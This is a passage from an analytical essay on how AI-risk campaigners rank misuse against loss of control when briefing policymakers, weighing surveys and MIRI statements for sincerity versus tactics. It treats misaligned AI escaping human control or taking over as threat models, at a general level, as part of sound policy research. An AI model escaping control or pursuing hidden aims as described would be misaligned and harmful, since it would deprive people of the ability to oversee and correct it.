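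Scott Alexander replied that these people had been open. Amodei had publicly given a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly", and Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of doom at 50 percent. Alexander also thought that careful wording reached people whom MIRI had put off. He blamed MIRI for an earlier strategic failure, because it had told Silicon Valley that AI would be immensely powerful, and investors paid less attention to its warning about AI destroying the world.

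Bensinger answered that occasional frank remarks are not enough. He wanted to judge a company by its average statement, giving more weight to the ones it works hardest to publicize. By that measure Anthropic did badly, because Amodei had given his 25 percent estimate only when an interviewer asked for a number, and the company had never put such a warning on its front page. Another participant, who knew the Open Philanthropy staff well, thought Bensinger had misdescribed their views. He also thought Amodei sounded calmer about misalignment because he was less worried about it. If so, the dispute over candor came partly from disagreement about how hard alignment is.

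Bensinger also denied that MIRI had sped up AI overall. He said that one of the most annoying limits on his work in his 13 years there had been MIRI's extreme caution about messages that could bring powerful AI sooner. So although he argues for candor, he accepts that some true statements are too dangerous to publicize, and his dispute with Alexander is partly about which ones.

*You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, an essay prompted by Bensinger's remarks, argues that nobody can predict the effects of strategic speech well enough to rely on them. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme.) A speaker would have to foresee how allies, opponents and the media will react to the speech, and then to one another. The essay's main example is "Defund the Police", a slogan that activists adopted in 2020 to make milder reforms look moderate.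 Republicans attached it to Democrats who had never supported it, and the milder reforms suffered too.

The essay mostly sides with Bensinger, but its argument also counts against his worry about misuse. The claim that warning about misuse will make governments race is a prediction about how powerful institutions will react to speech and then to each other. A person who withholds a true warning because of that prediction is doing what the essay condemns. Bensinger can still appeal to his forecast about control, but only for superintelligence. The essay is also unsure how far its advice applies to diplomacy and lawmaking, where professionals get quick feedback on what works. Briefing a minister may be more like those cases than like writing an essay.

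Someone who regularly briefs European officials thought both sides were arguing about the wrong problem, because the choice of message mattered less than the shortage of people talking to policymakers. He estimated that 2 percent of the policymakers he met knew enough about the danger to have an opinion, and that another 10 percent or so had heard something about it, mostly from people who dismissed it. The remaining 88 percent, including some in very important positions, had never discussed it.

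These are one person's estimates, and they may not apply to Washington. But if they are roughly right, very few officials have heard a message about misalignment, let alone misunderstood it. The message still matters, because the first account an official hears may be the one they remember.

Strategic caution can also contribute to such ignorance. The think tank head who described the post-Mythos meetings had been invited to sign a joint submission to an international consultation. Around ten organizations were involved, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI. To avoid scaring off senior officials, the text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. After two weeks of hesitation, he declined and sent a separate text that named the risks.

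### Whether one warning crowds out another

Much of this debate assumes that officials and the public can worry about only so much, so that stressing one danger takes attention from another. Critics of messages like MIRI's often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms. In three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the US and the UK, such warnings made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, misinformation, job losses and other present harms, which they continued to prioritize. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present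 ones.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the result as an example of a general rule that people who worry about one danger from AI become more open to worrying about other dangers. If that is right, a warning about misuse could make officials more willing to hear about misalignment. But the experiments tested only whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms, not whether misuse warnings reduce concern about losing control.

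The participants were also ordinary members of the public, who can worry about several things at once, whereas a minister has limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, notes that the finding does not establish what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. For a halt, crowding out would matter most in institutions, because an agency that spends its whole budget on testing for bioweapons has no money left to test whether models have hidden aims.

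Even without any crowding out, governments could still race if they expected only their rivals to lose control.

### What silence about misuse costs

A campaigner who avoids talking about misuse leaves governments less prepared for attacks that AI already makes easier. Harvard's Belfer Center warns that one determined person with minimal training could cause a plague or famine, and thinks this is closer than policymakers assume. Whittlestone thinks AI could make cyberattacks on essential services much more frequent and severe, and advises governments to prepare within a year. Preparation takes time, so officials who first hear about the danger after an attack will have few good options.

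Someone who expects extinction might accept a higher risk of misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that silence makes an attack that kills 10 million people 10 percentage points more likely, which adds 1 million deaths on average. With about 8 billion people alive, silence would prevent as many deaths on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by only one in 8,000.

No one could detect an effect that small, and it could just as easily be in the opposite direction. Warnings about misuse have already led the US government to test models before their release, and such tests might one day catch a misaligned model. If they lowered the chance of extinction by one in 8,000, the same arithmetic would favor speaking just as strongly. The huge stakes therefore aren't a decisive reason for silence. Silence is known to leave people less protected from attacks, while it's uncertain whether warnings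 would speed up a race or slow it down.

Campaigners can also ask for protections that don't affect who builds the most powerful AI. Whittlestone suggests using AI to develop vaccines, which would help against engineered diseases, and improving governments' crisis plans, which could also help them notice early signs of worse threats. Another example is requiring companies that sell custom DNA to check whether an order includes part of a dangerous virus. According to Whittlestone, no country had made this mandatory by mid-2026. Such a rule would give no country a lead in AI, so fear of a race is a poor reason to leave it out of a briefing.

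## Whether the stated ranking of risks is belief or tactic

Some alignment pessimists expect talk of misuse to encourage an AI race, which gives them a reason to play down misuse however likely they think it is. They say loss of control is a far greater risk than misuse, and a listener who knows about their worry may ask whether they believe this ranking or just find it useful. The answer matters to officials because a ranking adjusted to influence people is a poor guide to which risks are greatest.

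Such a ranking could go wrong in at least three ways:

- Misreporting is saying what one doesn't believe. For example, a pessimist might privately think misuse and loss of control equally likely, but tell a minister that misuse is negligible.
- Selective emphasis is saying only some of what one believes. A pessimist might consider AI-assisted bioterrorism a serious danger and never bring it up.
- Convenient belief is coming to believe what is useful to say. Someone who has argued for years that nobody could control a superintelligence may stop noticing evidence that somebody could.

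Misreporting, selective emphasis and convenient belief call for different evidence. A confidential survey can expose misreporting, because people gain little by misstating their views when nobody can trace the answer to them. It can also expose some selective emphasis, if it asks about dangers the speaker leaves out in public. But it can't expose a convenient belief, because a person who holds one would give the same answer in private.

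### How much belief explains by itself

Bensinger's forecast that people will probably not control the first superintelligences can lead to a low ranking for misuse without any tactical motive. Let c be the chance that people control superintelligence, and m the chance that they misuse it catastrophically if they do. The chance of catastrophe from misuse is then c × m, and the chance from loss of control is at most 1 − c, since an AI that escapes control might not cause a catastrophe. In the table, m stays at 40 percent and only c changes. All the inputs are invented.

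| Chance that people control it | Catastrophe from misuse | Catastrophe from loss of control, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 95% |
| 35% | 14% | 65% |
| 60% | 24% | 40% |
| 95% | 38% | 5% |

The opinion of human nature is the same in all four rows. Yet someone in the top row can rate loss of control as a risk almost 50 times greater than misuse, while someone in the bottom row rates misuse as far greater. If every loss of control is catastrophic, misuse is the greater risk only when the chance of keeping control is above 71 percent. If half of those losses are harmless, the threshold falls to 56 percent.

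The ranking also depends on how people count failed attempts at misuse. One forum commenter argued that if someone tries to become a dictator with an AI but fails to align it, the disaster should count as an accident, because the person's aims made no difference to the outcome. If 40 percent of those who build a superintelligence would misuse it given the chance, then 38 of the 95 percentage points in the top row would come from would-be abusers who lost control of their own AI. A pessimist can therefore put the risk of misuse at 2 percent and still have a very low opinion of the people building AI.

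But this calculation covers only superintelligence, so a pessimist who never mentions misuse of weaker AI must have another reason.

That reason could still be a sincere belief about priorities. An engineered pandemic that killed tens of millions of people would be much less bad than extinction, and many other people already work on preventing such pandemics. In a February 2026 poll at a summit on existential risk, one respondent wrote that national security agencies were likely to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism, so people at the summit should spend less on it. A pessimist might also stay silent for fear of starting a race, and the arithmetic is consistent with either motive.

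### What experts say in confidence

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, came closest to asking the right people the right question. In August 2020 they contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, including some at MIRI, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. One scenario was misuse, another was a war made worse by AI, and three involved misaligned AI.

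The median estimate for misuse was between 10 and 12.5 percent, depending on where the five similar medians fell, and the median total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50 percent. So these researchers also ranked misuse well below misalignment when only their pooled answers would be published. But the ratio was four or five to one, roughly the same as in the 35 percent row of the table and much smaller than in the top row.

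This makes the pessimists' ranking look extreme among their colleagues, but it doesn't show that they misreport it. Clarke and colleagues didn't publish separate results for MIRI, and individual answers varied widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 percent or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey also defined catastrophe very broadly. In the LessWrong discussion of the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the researchers confirmed that the definition included cases where humanity suffers because it used AI too little, and agreed they should have made this clearer.

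AI researchers generally are more concerned about misuse than about misaligned AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which 1,345 participants considered 11 scenarios for the next 30 years. Seventy-three percent thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same share said so about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Misaligned AI was not among the five scenarios that worried the most people. But participants may have been concerned about a scenario because they thought it was likely or because it would be disastrous, and the survey results don't show which.

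A newer study did ask about probabilities. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Five of the results bear on misuse, misalignment and racing:

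| Risk | If organizations add no new precautions | With cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition to develop AI quickly | 17% | 7% |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% |

Deliberate attacks scored slightly higher than misalignment, but the figures are too uncertain to show a clear difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks ran from about 15 to 27.5 percent. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so the figures in different rows come from different groups of people. The top row includes both misuse and misalignment because it covers any mass harm from an AI's dangerous abilities, whether or not a person intended it.

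More importantly, the threshold for a catastrophe was much lower than extinction. A million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses counted, and a large cyberattack might cause such losses without killing anyone. Someone could sincerely rank misuse as the most likely cause of a catastrophe by this definition while considering it the smallest threat to humanity's survival. The low threshold and the short time horizon probably explain much of the difference from the 2020 survey. Saeri and colleagues asked mostly about years in which even pessimists expect people to be able to misuse AI.

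Experts' written comments also show more concern about people than about machines, though they are weaker evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) includes selected answers to a question about the biggest misconception about catastrophic AI risk. One expert replied that the most pressing current danger is "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil AI. Another pointed to harms that build up slowly, such as fake news and growing inequality.

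The February 2026 summit poll covered people much closer to the pessimists. Of the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, 43 wanted people working on existential risk to put more resources into preventing humans from using AI to take over. On average, they leaned very slightly toward spending less on misaligned AI. These answers don't necessarily reveal a private ranking that contradicts the public one, because the question was about where extra resources should go. An attendee might have thought misalignment was the greater danger but that human takeover was more neglected. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more work on misalignment.

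A critic of the summit poll also said that the organizers had invited people with similar views, and that the recommended reading promoted concern about human takeover. An organizer replied that many of the memos in that reading were prominent because attendees had voted for them. Either way, attendees weren't hiding this concern, since they argued for it in their memos.

None of these surveys matched individuals' private answers with their public statements, which would be the direct test for misreporting.

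### Whether the ranking came before the worry

If pessimists had ranked misuse lower to avoid a race, the low ranking should have appeared after they began to worry that warnings about misuse would speed one up. The dates mostly suggest the reverse order. Since the early 2000s, Yudkowsky has had a reason to fear AI no matter who builds it, whereas Campos's post dates from 2023 and Bensinger's comment from 2024.

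The disagreement about ranking is older than those posts. In March 2016, economist Bryan Caplan responded to Yudkowsky's claim that AIs might well be dangerously "un-nice" (Econlib, 2016). Caplan found this plausible, but "only because many governments will create un-nice AIs on purpose". Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that the argument had to be about probabilities and not just possibilities. So people were already arguing over whether the danger lay in AI itself or in its owners, and their argument did not depend on how governments interpret warnings.

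The order of events isn't entirely clear, though. A MIRI research fellow contributed to the 2013 model of an AI race, and by Bensinger's account MIRI had long been wary of messages that could speed up AI. Alexander's 2015 essay on OpenAI already combined doubts about control with worry about racing. So the worry about discussing misuse probably didn't create the ranking, but it could have made pessimists more committed to it.

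### Misuse in MIRI's 2025 research agenda

MIRI's researchers have conceded several points about misuse that help the other side. Someone who distorts the truth for effect will usually avoid making such concessions.

The clearest are in Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It names misuse as one of four main risks, alongside loss of control, war between great powers, and a permanent bad regime such as a global dictatorship. It calls loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. It then rates how much of each risk remains under four possible futures:

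| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US government project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies, little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

According to these ratings, a US government project of the kind Aschenbrenner proposed would do much better against misuse than leaving AI to private companies, and no worse on loss of control. It would do somewhat worse on war and dictatorship. An official who worried most about terrorists could therefore cite MIRI's own researchers in favor of the project Bensinger feared. Barnett and Scher call that project reckless, but they list research questions whose answers would make it somewhat safer, including how the US could secure its lead.

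The concession weakens their case less than it might seem, because the halt they favor also gets a low rating for misuse. An official who accepted all the ratings would choose the halt. But they also concede that somebody could abuse the power to enforce it for authoritarian ends. They describe the halt as hard to carry out and an incomplete strategy.

The agenda is also written partly for the US national security community, the audience that Bensinger thought might take misuse as a reason to race. Barnett and Scher tell that audience that openly released models could greatly increase the danger from malicious actors, for example by helping them develop biological weapons. They present the ability to halt AI as useful against terrorism, even for readers who doubt that alignment is hard. Using misuse warnings to win support for a halt is hard to reconcile with a rule that MIRI staff must keep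 quiet about misuse.

The agenda is weaker evidence about MIRI as a whole, since it gives only the team's views. Its definition of misuse also includes incautious people causing a catastrophe by accident, so the ratings don't apply only to bad actors.

Other staff have made similar concessions. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon doubted that it makes sense to speak of controlling a superintelligence. But he said that anyone who could control one would become enormously powerful, and called this a concern separate from extinction. Someone who sincerely puts the chance of control at a few percent would be expected to answer this way, because misuse becomes a serious risk once control is assumed to work.

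### Misuse in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

MIRI's best-known public statement, Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), gives misuse much less space. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), its main claim is that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. The warning applies to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet", as quoted in Kannegieter's Lawfare review. If the book is right, a terrorist with superintelligence is no more dangerous than a well-meaning company with it, and misuse of superintelligence plays no part in the argument.

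Kannegieter thought the book left three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. The answers affect how high misuse ranks among the risks. If alignment is fairly easy, people will probably control superintelligence and could abuse it. If misaligned AIs usually fail to take over, loss of control is less catastrophic. Before superintelligence exists, people could use weaker AI to cause enormous harm, whatever happens later.

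A reviewer for Mind Matters (2025) objected that the book ignores present abuses, such as banks using biased AI to judge borrowers and companies using it to screen job applicants. The objection describes the book's emphasis fairly, but it isn't evidence that the emphasis is a tactic, because authors who expect everyone to die would naturally write about that.

The book's official online supplement explains the emphasis. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, responds to the suggestion that people afraid of superintelligence should talk instead about job losses, water use or terrorists with chatbots. He accepts that bioterrorism is a real issue but gives four reasons against this approach:

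- It is dishonest, and people notice when someone is arguing about issues they privately consider secondary.
- It is probably unnecessary, because elected officials have responded better to direct talk about superintelligence.
- Measures against bioterrorism or deepfakes mostly won't stop anyone from building superintelligence.
- There may not be time to lead officials gradually from familiar dangers to unfamiliar ones.

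Soares supports the claim about officials by describing dinners where someone raised AI-assisted terrorism and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of AI that improves itself and wipes everyone out. He also writes that friends in policy spent years warning about bioterrorists with chatbots without achieving anything that would prevent superintelligence. These are his own impressions, and officials who dine with him may be unusually receptive.

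The fear of encouraging a race isn't among the four reasons. The supplement addresses almost exactly the question that Bensinger was answering, so if the race worry were MIRI's main reason for giving misuse little space, Soares would probably have included it. He had no need to hide it, since Bensinger had already published it under his own name.

### What pessimists have admitted

No alignment pessimist appears to have admitted to ranking misuse lower in public than in private. This is only weak evidence of honesty, because anyone who misstated their ranking to prevent a race would defeat the purpose by admitting it. General promises of candor don't prove much either, since a less honest campaigner could make them too. Yudkowsky, for example, said in an interview about the book that someone "just has to say what's actually happening" and see how the world responds (quoted in Albergotti,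 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*).

Corrections that weaken a speaker's own message are better evidence of what the speaker believes. In the exchange with Dai, Bensinger quoted Soares as saying that many people think he considers alignment extraordinarily hard on a purely technical level, and that this is "flatly false". Soares thought alignment was a fairly normal scientific problem, made harder because people probably have to master it before they have much experience with AGI. He had lost hope mainly because nobody seemed to be working on the hardest parts. A campaigner willing to misreport his views would have had little reason to correct the more frightening version.

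The evidence of selective emphasis is stronger. Bensinger's worry about racing gives him a tactical reason to say less about misuse, but he stated it in the same sentence as his low estimate of human control. His ranking and his tactics both follow from that estimate, so the tactical reason doesn't show that the estimate is insincere.

Ruthenis comes closer to the suspected pattern, having given misuse great weight and recommended not discussing it with officials. But Ruthenis isn't a spokesperson for MIRI, and published the advice on a public forum. A person can evidently hold such a view, but one case can't show how common it is.

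### Beliefs that are useful to hold

Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Astral Codex Ten, raised the possibility that people believe what is convenient. He compared MIRI with "incrementalists", who prefer a moderate approach. He thinks both sides honestly believe their positions and don't want to change their message for the sake of public relations, but that both also "coincidentally" think their own message is better public relations.

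One explanation for the coincidence Alexander noticed is that people come to believe the message they already give. Another is that people who think officials respond to blunt warnings are more likely to join MIRI, while those who think officials respond to moderation are more likely to join a conventional think tank. This sorting could produce the coincidence without anyone changing their mind.

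The forecast that nobody will control superintelligence is convenient for a campaign to halt AI. If the forecast is true, the campaign doesn't have to settle whether America or China would be the better owner, and it has a strong argument against racing. An organization in that position could easily examine the forecast less critically than it should.

MIRI's history is some evidence against the view that its stated ranking of risks is a tactic. It first gave up its original aim of building smarter-than-human AI quickly, and later its hope that alignment research would succeed in time. Both changes made its existing plans look bad. But MIRI has since campaigned for a halt, so its pessimism now suits its work much better.

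In the 2020 survey of other researchers by Clarke and colleagues, 69 percent said that since entering the field they had come to think it less likely that a single hostile AI would quickly take over the world. Clarke and colleagues cautioned that some might have come to expect other disasters first. Still, people whose careers depended on concern about AI were able to become less convinced of its most famous danger.

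Future events could provide a better test. Bensinger said that major progress on alignment would be a reason to be less sure about a halt. If such progress comes and MIRI raises its estimate of human control, its warnings about misuse should become more prominent. If MIRI keeps finding new reasons to leave the estimate unchanged, the suspicion that it believes what is convenient will be stronger. But as Dai had pointed out, people may not agree on whether the progress is real.

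### The same tests for those who stress misuse

A high rank for misuse can reflect belief just as easily as tactics. Aschenbrenner reportedly put the chance of doom at 5 percent, which places him near the bottom row of the earlier table, where misuse far outweighs loss of control. He could therefore call misuse the greatest existential risk from AGI without exaggerating it.

National security professionals also rank misuse highly in private. Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* survey collected confidential answers from 111 American practitioners and experts. Seventy-two percent put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to US national security from AI, more than chose any other threat. Officials who stress misuse in public therefore probably believe what they say.

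But many of the same respondents also took loss of control seriously. A third expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Forty percent saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. The US order of June 2026, however, left out loss of control. The respondents may not have written the order, and the Institute for Security and Technology ran the project with the Future of Life Institute, whose involvement may have attracted people already worried about AI. Even so, official documents may understate how many security professionals fear losing control.

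People who stress misuse ranked it highly before the present debate, as Caplan did in 2016. He also weakened the alarm by conceding, in his Econlib response, that the prospect of governments deliberately making dangerous AIs frightened him no more than existing dangerous governments did.

Some writers, like Bensinger, mix belief with persuasion. In a talk published as *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would give and the dangerous technologies it would make easier to create, rather than an AI getting out of control. He added that many people find a rogue AI implausible and therefore wrongly dismiss the risk of extinction. So he believes in the danger he stresses and also has reason to think that stressing it will persuade more people. He also said that much alignment research speeds up progress toward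 catastrophic capabilities, which his argument did not strictly require. This claim was likely to annoy many natural allies, which makes a purely tactical motive less likely.

AI companies have more obvious incentives. Warning that criminals could misuse a model implies that the model is powerful and does what its users ask, both of which customers want, while warning that the company might lose control of it is much worse for sales. This is a reason to expect companies to talk about misuse more readily than loss of control, even if their staff worry about both. It doesn't show that their misuse warnings are false. Mythos, for example, could find and exploit software flaws.

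The clearest admissions of selective emphasis come from people who fear loss of control but say less about it in public. The think tank head who briefs European officials wrote that almost all the think tanks whose staff discuss existential risk freely with him obscure it in their public messages. He admitted that his own organization had done this too when someone persuaded the staff to drop the page about risks from its redesigned website to look more respectable, which he later decided was a mistake.

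His organization also looked at 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. About 7 percent discussed loss of control in a broad sense, and fewer than 1 percent explicitly mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Most of the submitting groups probably had other concerns, but some left out their greatest fear on purpose. Anyone judging expert opinion by the submissions alone would therefore underestimate how many people worry about misalignment.
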